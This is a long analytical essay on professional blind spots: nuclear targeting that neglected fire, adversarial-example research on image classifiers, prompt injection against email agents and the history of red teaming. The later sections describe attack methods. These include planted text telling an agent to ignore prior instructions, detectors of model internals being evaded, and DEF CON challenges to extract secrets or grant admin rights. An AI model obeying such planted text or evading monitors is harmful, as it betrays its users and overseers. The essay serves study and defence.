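A nuclear explosion sends out a wave of compressed air, which crushes buildings, and a pulse of heat, which ignites paper, wood and fabric over a wide area at almost the same moment. In a city, the many small fires can merge and heat a huge volume of air, as Eden describes in the American Physical Society's *Physics & Society* (2005). As that air rises, cooler air rushes in from the edges at hurricane force and feeds the flames. Physicists call this a mass fire, commonly known as a firestorm. The Hiroshima bomb, equivalent to 15 kilotons of TNT, burned out 4.4 square miles within hours.

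For weapons of roughly 100 kilotons or more, Eden expects severe fire damage to reach two to five times as far as severe blast damage under most circumstances. Area grows with the square of distance, so fire would severely damage 4 to 25 times as much ground. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, cites an interview in which Eden gave a more cautious estimate, that mass fires double the damage.

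### How blast came to look more predictable

Eden's account begins before the Second World War, when American air planners wanted to destroy specific installations, such as individual factories, with high explosives. Their intelligence analysts therefore studied how much force was needed to knock down different structures. American bombers later burned Tokyo and other cities, but the analysts kept working on the original question.

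That question shaped the data they collected in 1945. The US Strategic Bombing Survey sent teams to Hiroshima and Nagasaki with instructions to measure blast damage. In a 2005 letter to *Physics Today*, the physicist Harold Brode recalls that several of the survey's authors were annoyed that the fires made this harder. They documented the fire damage in detail but treated it as an obstacle to the measurement.

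To turn the measurements into predictions, the Air Force then relied on civil engineers such as Nathan Newmark of the University of Illinois, who knew how structures respond to sudden loads. Brode says no comparable experts on fire took part. By the early 1950s the analysts had a working system of "vulnerability numbers", which rated how well each type of target would withstand blast. A planner could use a target's number to work out how likely a given weapon was to destroy it from a given distance.

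Nuclear tests in the Nevada desert improved the blast figures further. For a test on 17 March 1953, engineers built a house that looked ordinary but, as Burr reports from Eden's book, was made highly fire-resistant so that it would not burn before the blast wave hit. John G. Lewis, who worked on weapons effects from 1951, wrote to *Physics Today* that his colleagues separated heat and blast experiments so that the two effects would not interact. They also mostly tested simplified structures that suited their theories, rather than copies of Japanese buildings. Lewis says that fire became less important as these results replaced the Japanese data.

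After a decade of this work, an analyst could predict what a bomb's blast would do to a concrete building two miles away but could not make a comparable prediction for fire. In Eden's account, people believed that blast was inherently predictable and fire was not, when the difference was in their own knowledge. That belief gave them a reason to spend the next year's money on blast, which widened the gap in knowledge.

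Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015), in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, give a similar account of funding. Blast seemed easier to calculate, so it received "focused attention and healthy funding", while fire got less attention and never entered the damage calculations. They take the difficulty of quantifying fire as their starting point, whereas Eden thinks much of that difficulty came from decades of not trying. The funding history is consistent with both views.

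### Officials who objected

Some people in government did point out the omission of fire damage. In 1952, analysts at RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, told officials, including President Truman, that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm out to four miles. In 1960, a new joint planning staff produced the first unified nuclear war plan. Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates, White House science adviser George Kistiakowsky, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained that it considered only blast. Burke added that the wrecked facilities at Hiroshima, which nobody ever repaired, would not have counted as adequately damaged under the plan.

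In a June 1961 study, the planning staff dealt with the subject briefly, writing that firestorms "may or may not occur" and citing Nagasaki as a city that had not had one. Eden disputes the example, arguing that a mass fire did burn Nagasaki and that the sides of its valley acted like a fireplace.

### The effect on weapon numbers and casualty estimates

Planners who underestimate what one weapon does will ask for more weapons. Suppose that each weapon has an independent probability *p* of destroying a target. Then *n* weapons destroy it with probability

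$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If the plan requires a probability of 80% and blast alone gives *p* = 0.6, two weapons are needed, which together reach 84%. If counting fire raises *p* to 0.85, one weapon is enough. Kistiakowsky warned President Eisenhower in 1960 that the plan contained "unnecessary and undesirable overkill", though he blamed its high damage standards as well as its omission of fire damage.

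Eden considers the underestimate an important part of why the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads. CISAC's *Whole World on Fire* summary, from her research centre at Stanford, goes further and says that the United States built far more warheads than its war plans needed. That is plausible for targets in cities, but the size of the effect is unknown. Neither Eden's article nor Burr's commentary estimates how many warheads fire would have made unnecessary. Buried missile silos do not burn, and planners could have assigned a weapon saved on one target to another. Frankel and colleagues say only that fuller assessments "might support lower arsenal levels".

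The clearest example of an underestimate comes from 2002, when India and Pakistan seemed close to war. American officials warned both governments using an intelligence assessment that estimated twelve million immediate deaths from a nuclear exchange. According to Eden's American Physical Society article, the estimate left out deaths from mass fire.

Analysts probably left fire out because they used the method they had. During the Cold War, an underestimate suited anyone who wanted more bombs, so the Air Force could have ignored fire for convenience. But in 2002 the American government wanted the estimate to be frightening, and its analysts still left fire out.

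### The attempt to add fire

In the late 1970s Brode, who had spent most of his career on blast, began working on fire with a small team at Pacific-Sierra Research, a contractor. The Federal Emergency Management Agency funded the work at first, and the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for research on weapons effects, funded it later. In 1983 Brode and his colleague Richard Small argued that fire predictions could be as reliable as blast predictions. Later that year a public controversy began over "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet, and the controversy brought the team more money.

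By the early 1990s, Brode's group and military planners had calculated the combined fire and blast damage for 50 sample targets, and then for 300. They had also found a way to express fire damage within the existing system of vulnerability numbers, so planners would not have needed to learn a new system. The government came close to adopting the method early in 1991 but had shelved the project by the end of the year.

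Eden's two reasons are that the Cold War was over and that Brode's supporters could not persuade senior officers that the change was either necessary or feasible. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled further research. He doubted that anyone could predict fire and didn't think the plan needed to account for it, saying that "fire is gravy" because it only made everything worse.

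If the number of weapons is fixed and blast will destroy the targets anyway, Colley was right that a planner doesn't need to know about fire. But anyone deciding how many weapons to keep, or estimating how many civilians an attack would kill, needs to know the extra damage from fire. Colley's answer is understandable, because Colley's job was to write a plan for the weapons available.

### Zimmerman's objection

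In *Whole World on Fire*, a *Physics Today* review of Eden's book of the same name, the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) points out that nobody could calculate mass fires reliably until the 1980s. Weapons were scarce and expensive in the early decades, so planners had good reason to rely on the effect they could count on. Zimmerman attributed the neglect of fire damage to ordinary caution and government inertia, and accused Eden of seeing a conspiracy.

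Eden had not alleged a conspiracy. In her reply, she wrote that she had argued "vigorously" against explaining the neglect by the organisations' interests, let alone by a plot. Brode and Lewis, who had both been insiders, agreed that there was no conspiracy. Zimmerman then conceded that "perhaps" the word was a mistake, and apologised for having misreported the size and height of the explosions in Eden's opening chapter. Zimmerman's "inertia" is close to what Eden describes. Eden says the same of "organizational momentum", which Hughes proposed as an alternative to her frames.

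The argument about uncertainty is more serious. A commander who must put an airfield out of action wants a guaranteed minimum of damage, and rain might prevent a fire, so it is sensibly cautious to count only blast. Using the same figures to estimate civilian deaths is not cautious, because a minimum may understate how many people would die.

Blast predictions were not very exact either. A 1990 guide for staff officers, which Eden cites, warned that the predicted range of blast could be wrong by 30% even over open ground, so the true area of damage could be between about half and 1.7 times the prediction. Planners accepted that much uncertainty about blast but left fire out entirely, which amounts to assuming that fire does no damage. This was a strange assumption given that, according to Zimmerman's own review, physicists had understood since 1950 that the largest weapons are mainly useful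 for starting fires.

According to Zimmerman, Eden's book quotes Brode as saying that planners could have included fire in 1948, 1954 or 1958. Brode had a method to defend, and hindsight may have made this look easier than it was. But Zimmerman also allows that early tests combining several effects might have provided the tools to calculate how fires start and spread. There was well over a decade to run such tests before the 1963 test ban treaty ended explosions in the atmosphere, but the Atomic Energy Commission gave priority to improving the weapons themselves.

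### Which of Eden's claims hold up

Her claim about how the neglect sustained itself is well supported. Lewis and Brode confirm much of it from their own careers, and even Zimmerman accepts that the agencies failed to change for five decades.

Her claim that fire is as predictable as blast is less secure. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden explains that two groups of researchers disagreed about it. Brode and the MIT physicist Theodore Postol treated the whole burning area as a single source of heat. The other group used a "percolation" model, in which fire spreads from one place to the next, so the result depends on many local details. Eden found Brode and Postol convincing and decided to write as though the matter were settled. She admitted the risk that they could be wrong about the physics.

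The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) gives some reason to doubt Eden's statement that mass fire would follow "in almost every circumstance" in a city or suburb. It says that a nuclear explosion could cause either a firestorm or a conflagration, which is a moving fire driven by wind. The usual criteria for a firestorm include light winds and at least 40 kilograms of burnable material per square metre, but one inventory of American cities found averages of only 14 to 21. That threshold is weakly supported, because researchers took it from an estimate for Hiroshima, and a conflagration can also destroy a city. Even so, Eden's claim goes beyond this evidence.

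Her rejection of self-interest as an explanation also deserves some caution. In February 1957 Captain John Morse, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study which concluded that smaller bombs would suffice if planners counted all the effects of an explosion. Morse said that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. Burke regarded the joint planning staff as an Air Force grab for power, so the Navy had its own reasons to find fault with the plan. Even without a conspiracy, an organisation may be slow to look for an error that benefits it.

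A comparison with other countries would help separate these explanations. If British or Soviet planners had no tradition of precision bombing and did count fire damage, Eden's case would be much stronger. She asked historians and a few retired Russian generals but never got a clear answer.

### A test for other cases

The history suggests that a claim that a frame caused neglect is most convincing when people could have produced the missing knowledge at the time but nobody was paid to do so. If the knowledge was out of reach, the lack of evidence explains the neglect well enough. Officials' interests and politics need a closer look when the knowledge was available and they set it aside.

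The government did pay for research on fire. The catalogue of the Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence* lists reports from annual meetings of fire researchers under contract to the Office of Civil Defense, the fifth of which was in 1967. The researchers discussed how fire spreads, how fire departments would cope and whether the public could put out small fires after an attack. One project was an exploratory analysis of firestorms. Their job was to protect American cities, and Brode's team was the first to get sustained funding to turn the study of fire into figures for targeting.

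Like fire damage, electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics, was hard to quantify, and planners left it out of their damage calculations, according to Frankel and colleagues. But after a test in July 1962 put out street lights in Honolulu, some 800 nautical miles away, the Pentagon spent two decades studying the pulse because it threatened the military's own equipment. Difficulty alone did not stop the Pentagon from funding research on an effect it needed to understand.

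The test gives different results for fire in different periods. The frame explains a lot before 1963, because nuclear tests were under way and nobody used them to find out how blast and fire work together. Lack of evidence is a better excuse between the 1963 test ban treaty and the late 1970s. By 1991 a method existed, but the end of the Cold War might have stopped the project whatever the officers believed about fire.

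The test for neglect requires both an unfunded study and evidence that someone raised the problem at the time, with enough standing for the people in charge to have acted. For fire, the complaints of Gates, Burke and Kistiakowsky in 1960 meet the second condition.

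## How machine learning researchers took up the security problem of adversarial examples

Machine learning researchers studying how to fool image classifiers found a version of the problem that they could write in one line and score automatically. They worked on it for a decade, even though hardly anyone could name an attacker who would need to fool a classifier that way. American nuclear planners, by contrast, left fire out of their calculations partly because they found it hard to quantify.

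An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model make a mistake. Spammers were producing them long before the term existed, by misspelling the words that filters looked for, and security researchers had studied such tricks since at least the mid-2000s. A 2013 discovery by Christian Szegedy and colleagues made the subject popular. They took pictures that a state-of-the-art image-recognition neural network labelled correctly and changed the pixels very slightly. The network then labelled the pictures differently, although a person could usually see no change.

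Adversarial examples were interesting even without an attacker, because they showed that neural networks did not process images the way people do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that the early work had no security motive. Security became a motive later, when dozens of papers proposed defences and described small changes to images as a danger to self-driving cars and other products.

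### A bound on the change

Let *f* be a classifier and *x* an image whose correct label is *y*. In the standard problem, the attacker looks for a second image *x*′ such that

$$f(x')\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon$$

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and *ε* is the largest size the attacker is allowed. *p* selects a norm, a way of measuring size. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single pixel. Under ℓ2, it is the straight-line distance between the two images, with each pixel treated as a dimension. Under ℓ0, which is loosely called a norm, it is the number of altered pixels. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a typical limit of 8/255 per pixel. Computers usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each pixel by up to eight steps.

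A made-up classifier shows how such small changes add up. It takes grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight, either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the 10,000 results and labels the image a stop sign if the total is above zero. One photograph scores 2. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 8/255 (about 0.031) and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.00031, but 10,000 of them lower it by 3.1, to −1.1, so the classifier no longer labels the image a stop sign.

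Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.03, because the ups and downs would mostly cancel. Whether this classifier counts as "robust" on this photograph also depends on the limit. The attack still works at 6/255, but at 5/255 the score stays just above zero.

Real neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but an attacker who knows a network's internal values can compute how its error changes with each pixel and use those rates of change in place of the weights. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published this shortcut in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method.

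### A score for every defence

The bounded problem gave researchers the kind of benchmark they were used to. They could take a standard set of test images, attack each one and report the percentage the model still classified correctly. They didn't have to pay anyone to label the altered images, because any image within *ε* of a picture of a cat counted as a cat. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors had intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems.

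It also gave them something to train on. The best-known defence, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, looks for model parameters *θ* that keep the loss *L* small even after the worst permitted change *δ*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

This combines the average that safety researchers use with the worst case that security researchers use. The attacker picks *δ*, but the starting image *x* comes at random from ordinary use, and the result is an average over these images. Someone attacking a real system can often pick the starting image too.

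The score could also overstate a defence's robustness to the changes it was meant to cover. Finding the worst change exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case, so researchers use an approximate attack, which can miss changes that would defeat the defence. Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye showed in three papers that 18 published defences were less robust than first reported. Gilmer and colleagues mention one sign of this problem, a defence that seems to hold up better against an attacker with full knowledge of the model than against one with none. That can't be right, because the better-informed attacker could always ignore the extra knowledge.

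Carlini and Wagner published on the bounded problem at a leading security conference in 2017, so machine learning researchers were not the only ones working on it. Still, the older security work on spam and malware developed largely separately from the newer work on images.

### What a real attacker would do

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for a realistic case of each.

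| Class of attack | What the attacker may submit | Realistic example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can notice | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition while guards watch |
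| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The bounded problem is closest to the top row, the only row without an example. Someone pirating a boxing match starts with a given video, as the standard problem assumes, but has no reason to hide the changes, because viewers want to see the fight for free and will put up with a cropped picture or one filmed off a television.

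In the defence papers' most common example, an attacker alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so carmakers already need a system that copes with a missing sign. Gilmer and colleagues make similar arguments about the other common examples. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets can spray the number plate with a coating that overexposes photographs, which also prevents a human reviewer from reading it. A cheque altered to fool a cash machine will draw attention once a bank clerk compares it with the transaction, so ordinary forgery may work better.

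Gilmer and colleagues also propose the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. If a classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary images, this takes 20 tries on average. Many of the defences they reviewed made the classifier worse on ordinary images, and so easier to beat in this way. If a defence raises the error rate to 10%, the attacker needs only ten tries on average.

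Gilmer and colleagues ran their own experiment on Madry's defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken with the small changes it was designed to resist. They left the digit alone and altered the background pixels as much as they liked. The digit stayed readable, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. They then drew a single line across the image at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the model, and typically needed six attempts to cause an error. The defence did not protect against large, obvious changes, which are what a pirate or a spammer would use.

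The five critics came from machine learning rather than computer security. All of them worked at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, or at Princeton, and one of them, Goodfellow, had helped to set the toy problem. But they asked researchers to adopt a habit from computer security. Anyone who claims a security motive, they argued, should name at least one real system and say what its attacker can do.

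Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on some points in the paper. He argued that counting errors on ordinary images is misleading because an attacker cares about how easy errors are to find and repeat. The errors that the fast gradient sign method finds are a vanishingly small share of all possible images, yet an attacker can produce them nearly every time. Goodfellow would choose a defence based on how often attacks are likely to occur. One defence that he had helped to develop would break even if 7.1% of inputs were attacks, which implies that it gained about 13 points of accuracy under attack for each point it lost on ordinary images. This approach is sensible, but it still assumes that attackers will stay within the set limits on how much they can change an image.

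### The Pentagon's programme

Seven months after that criticism, DARPA began a four-year programme on adversarial examples called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). In its launch announcement, DARPA (2019) again used the example of a stop sign, this time one that a model had mistaken for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

DARPA's detailed call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), was more careful. DARPA asked for a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and a testbed in which each test has its own threat model. It wanted the research to cover audio and video, and to include physical attacks, such as stickers on a sign, as well as changes to digital files. It also complained that existing tests often relied on "simplistic measures that are less relevant to security". Gilmer and colleagues had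 made much the same complaints, so DARPA's staff had clearly noticed the limits of the toy problem.

The measure of success was still accuracy. Let *N* be a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it and *P* its accuracy under attack with no defence. *B* is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and *M* its accuracy under attack with the new one. DARPA set targets for two ratios:

$$\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

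The first ratio is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores, and the second is that share divided by the share the existing defence restores. Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%, an existing defence brings it back to 38% and the new one to 66%. The ratios are then 0.7 and 2, DARPA's thresholds for images in the second of three phases. By the end, DARPA wanted the first ratio to exceed 0.95 for images, sound and video, and the second to exceed 3 for images and 100 for sound and video. A second ratio of 100 is possible only if the existing defence restores no more than about 1% of the lost accuracy, so DARPA must have thought that existing defences for sound and video were close to useless.

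The call's exclusions show most clearly how DARPA framed the problem. DARPA ruled out theft of data, general resistance to noise, and attacks on military systems or the use of military data. It also ruled out "generic cybersecurity of ML systems", because GARD was about weaknesses in the model itself and traditional security analysis was "better addressed elsewhere". Research teams could not develop new attacks, and the tests used published attacks, though DARPA promised to add new ones as they appeared in print. A security specialist would find this restriction odd, because most of the 18 broken defences were broken by people who first studied the defence and then designed an attack for it.

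In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, drew a similar distinction. He acknowledged that AI systems inherit all the vulnerabilities of ordinary software, then turned to the special vulnerabilities of AI, such as the way a sticker can make a model "misclassify that tank as a school bus".

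The machine learning frame probably shaped what GARD funded, but it isn't the only explanation for the programme. Armies face opponents who camouflage tanks, so the Pentagon had a better reason to worry about adversarial stickers than most companies did. Leaving ordinary cybersecurity to others may also have been a sensible division of labour. It would be neglect only if nobody else was funding security work on systems that contain machine learning, and the funding call doesn't show whether anyone was.

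DARPA's spending on this work was modest by Pentagon standards. The agency did not fix the size of awards in advance. UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* announced a $3.1 million award to a University of Maryland team, and Intel described its four-year contract with Georgia Tech only as "multimillion-dollar". According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025, when the work was ending. By comparison, DARPA says it has invested more than $2 billion in its wider AI Next campaign since 2018.

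The public got mainly tools for that money. DARPA (2021) released a first batch in December 2021, and DARPA's *GARD* page lists four. Armory is a testbed for repeating evaluations, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is software for attacking and defending models. APRICOT is a set of images for studying printed patches that fool object detectors in real scenes. A collection from Google Research contains deliberately simple defences for newcomers to practise on. The page gives no scores against the 0.95 targets. Turek said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of them to the Pentagon's AI office, but most defences in this field fail, so a state-of-the-art defence can still be weak.

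### What practitioners worry about

People who build machine learning products have mostly not treated adversarial examples as their problem. The title of a 2023 study by Jaron Mink and colleagues quotes one interviewee as saying "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy". They interviewed 21 people. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found a lack of exposure to the subject and its tools to be a main obstacle. It also cites interviews at 28 organisations, where most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure such systems, and a study with 72 participants in which security came second to making the product work.

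Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of machine learning security influenced how they saw the threat. As in Field's survey, worry about the threat could also have led people to read about it.

Practitioners could also be ignoring the research for a good reason. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues use cases from industry to argue that attackers get past machine learning systems with simple tactics, and that this is why security teams have not prioritised defences from the research literature. Gilmer and colleagues had already found many people fooling a phone app that identifies hot dogs, for example by photographing a dachshund in a hot dog costume. This evidence is limited because victims may never notice a subtle attack, but attackers have little reason to attempt one when a crude trick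 works.

Kakkad and colleagues tried to compare professional backgrounds directly by surveying 12 people who worked in security or machine learning. They report that concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. One would expect this pattern if professions shape what people fear, but the survey is much too small to establish it. Two tests linked a security background to concern, with *p*-values of 0.017 and 0.035. The two tests for a machine learning background gave 0.056 and 0.101, so one of them only narrowly missed the usual cut-off of 0.05. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning and nine in security, so at least seven had done both, and some participants came from a cybersecurity conference.

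Eight participants who knew neural networks chose the kind of attack that best described the danger to them. Five chose poisoning, in which the attacker adds bad data to the training set, and only two chose altering the input, the subject of the adversarial example literature.

The academic half of the study involved 15 students. Nearly all had played capture-the-flag games, in which players learn security by breaking into practice systems. Nine had learned about attacks on websites from these games, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning that way. It seems that security students weren't learning how to attack machine learning in their training either.

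### A decade of papers

Carlini's running list of papers on adversarial examples has passed 10,000 entries. Rando and colleagues, a group at Anthropic and ETH Zurich that includes Carlini, think this effort has produced little security. They write that even the toy problem of small, bounded changes to an input is still largely unsolved, and that many researchers still test their defences poorly.

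Part of the reason may be what researchers are rewarded for. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Security journals and conferences had 2.10 attack papers for each defence paper, compared with 1.12 in AI ones. NeurIPS had slightly more papers on defences than on attacks. Zhang argues that an attack paper needs to show only one failure, whereas a defence has to withstand everything reviewers can think of.

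The difference matches what each profession accepts as evidence, with security specialists valuing a working attack and machine learning researchers a new method with a better score. But the count covers privacy and other topics as well as adversarial examples, and all 16 reviews came from security venues, whose authors may be most familiar with attacks. The leading computer vision conferences belong to the AI side but don't fit the pattern, with between 4.64 and 17 attack papers for each defence paper. Companies may also keep their defences secret, which would make defensive work look scarcer than it is.

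### Prompt injection

Once language models began to read email and operate other software, the problem returned in a harder form as prompt injection, the attack in the invented hospital case. Riley Goodside, a data scientist, and Simon Willison, a software developer, described it in 2022. Although the flaw was in a machine learning model, the name that caught on came from ordinary software security. Willison took it from SQL injection, an old attack in which a website mistakes a visitor's text for a database command.

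Here the attacker's motive is clear, and the attack doesn't depend on an invisible change. But the problem is less neatly defined. An image attack began with a given picture and a limit on how much it could be changed. An attacker who sends an email can write anything, at any length, and can spread the attack over several messages. Rando and colleagues say that this makes it hard even to define a standard test for comparing defences.

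Searching for the worst attack has also become harder. Pixels vary almost smoothly, so a computer can follow the gradient towards an error. Text consists of separate words, so the same methods are slow and tend to produce gibberish. People still write stronger attacks by hand than these methods do, often by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Developers who train a model to resist attacks therefore train it mostly on the ones they already know.

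In one respect, prompt injection is easier to study than jailbreaks, where researchers first have to agree on whether an answer is harmful. If the planted text tells an agent to send an email, researchers can check whether the agent sent it. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues have built simulated workplaces in which researchers can measure this exactly, but adding new tasks takes a lot of work. A company may also change its model without notice, so nobody else can repeat the test.

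Rando and colleagues acknowledge that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, but they argue that this is progress against the average attack and that the worst case has barely improved. If a planted instruction fools an email agent once in 10,000 tries, the agent will do very well in most tests. But a criminal who sends it 10,000 different versions has about a 63% chance that at least one will work, assuming the attempts succeed or fail independently.

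Cutting the agent's permissions, as the hospital's security team would, protects against every wording of the attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But it also makes the agent less useful, so companies have a commercial reason to keep hoping for a more robust model.

### Was it useful basic research?

Defenders of the decade's work can argue that its value never depended on a realistic attacker. Goodfellow did so in a footnote to the 2018 critique, where he called research on small changes useful basic research that might matter for security later. Rando and colleagues partly agree. They accept scientific understanding as a proper aim alongside protecting real systems, provided that researchers say which they are pursuing. They also consider resistance to small changes necessary for security, though not sufficient. It is necessary because an attacker who can submit anything can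 also submit a slightly altered image.

The work did leave researchers with some useful habits. After 18 defences had failed, the careful ones learned to test their own proposals with attacks designed to defeat them. When others suggested protecting language models by monitoring their internal activity for signs of bad behaviour, Rando and colleagues could point out that similar detectors for images had looked good in 2017 and then failed. Newer attacks have since got past several of the language model detectors too.

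The methods have carried over less well. Gradient searches work poorly against text, and training a model to resist one kind of change has not made it resist others. Researchers hoped that a solution to the toy problem would generalise, but on the evidence so far it hasn't. It is harder to say what they would have achieved with a more realistic problem. Spam filtering is the obvious comparison, because researchers in that field worked from tricks that real spammers used. Their filters coped with those tricks, but years later there was still no perfect spam filter.

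Rando and colleagues nevertheless want more formal, limited problems, because researchers who can't measure progress on a small problem are unlikely to make any on a large one. They mention restricting a jailbreak to a prefix of fixed length as one possibility. For prompt injection, a real system could impose a similar limit. For example, an attacker who can send an agent only a calendar invitation has to fit the attack into the title and description. Researchers could then measure progress against the kind of realistic attacker that Gilmer's group wanted.

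## Red teaming from the military to language models

Machine learning researchers took the problem of adversarial examples from computer security, and AI companies took red teaming from the same field as a remedy. In red teaming, a group acts as an opponent to find weaknesses. Military planners used it to test their plans, and security specialists used it to test computer networks and the people who run them. By 2023, AI companies were using the term for exercises in which people typed prompts into a language model to see whether it would produce something harmful, often without anyone acting as an opponent. Governments soon wrote the practice into policy.

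### War games and network attacks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours of red and blue teams to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. RAND used the same colours in Cold War simulations for the American government, with red as the Soviet Union. In the Pentagon's Sigma games of the 1960s, senior officials acted out the war in Vietnam, and the red side sometimes had separate teams for China, North Vietnam and the Viet Cong.

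These games were meant to expose the faults in a plan before an enemy did. Such faults can also be found without a mock battle. After failing to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against whatever its other analysts believed. The US Army later opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to question their own side's assumptions. Its manual, the *Red Team Handbook*, was later renamed *The Applied Critical Thinking Handbook*.

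Computer security specialists turned the exercise into an attack on a real system. The National Security Agency (NSA) used red teams in the 1980s to look for weaknesses in classified systems, and in 1997 it played the attacker in a no-notice Pentagon exercise. A security red team today imitates the methods of a realistic attacker against the whole organisation, including its software, doors and staff. The team and its client first agree on rules of engagement, which specify what systems are off limits, how much damage is acceptable and whom to call if something goes wrong. Afterwards the team reports the weaknesses it found to the defenders, known as the blue team, so that they can fix them.

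### Prompting a model

According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI had heard of red teaming when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, unless they had worked in the military or in security. Some companies had already started red teaming their models, though. *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained online workers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. They came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the departments that decide what people may post on online platforms.

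For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and their own observation of three public events. In most exercises with language models, an organiser gathered critical thinkers, gave them access to the model, asked them to get undesirable behaviour out of it, and used the results to fix the model and test later ones. Practitioners called the prompts "attacks", but some were thinking of a criminal and others only of an unusual request.

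It is often hard to write a threat model for tests that involve prompting a chatbot. If a tester gets a chatbot to do a sum wrongly, there is no clear attacker, because the person who typed the question is also the one who gets the wrong answer. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, notes that some experts consider prompting closer to stress testing, in which engineers push software beyond its normal conditions. It also points out that these tests favour safety over security. Testers look at what the model writes, and seldom at whether somebody could steal the model or the data it can access.

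### The DEF CON exercise of 2023

AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the largest early public test in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Their press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, gives 2,244 participants and lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

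Participants had 50 minutes at a computer and earned points by completing challenges chosen from a list of 21. The organisers took this format from capture-the-flag, a game that security students play. They took the topics from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, match each challenge to one of its principles. Extracting a hidden credit card number came under privacy, for instance, and getting the model to state a stereotype came under discrimination.

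The table combines the number of conversations, from the slides, with success rates that ITPro Today took from the final report.

| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Do a calculation wrongly | 1,668 | 76% |
| Grant administrator rights at an invented company | 1,378 | More than half |
| Describe a place that doesn't exist | 1,069 | 61% |
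| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |
| Invent or misstate a law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority inconsistently through overcorrection | 191 | 40% |

The two puzzles most like ordinary hacking, the credit card and the administrator rights, drew 21% of all conversations. Hackers may have picked the problems their training had taught them to recognise. But overcorrection also took more work, because participants had to compare the model's answers about two groups, which made it less appealing when they had only 50 minutes.

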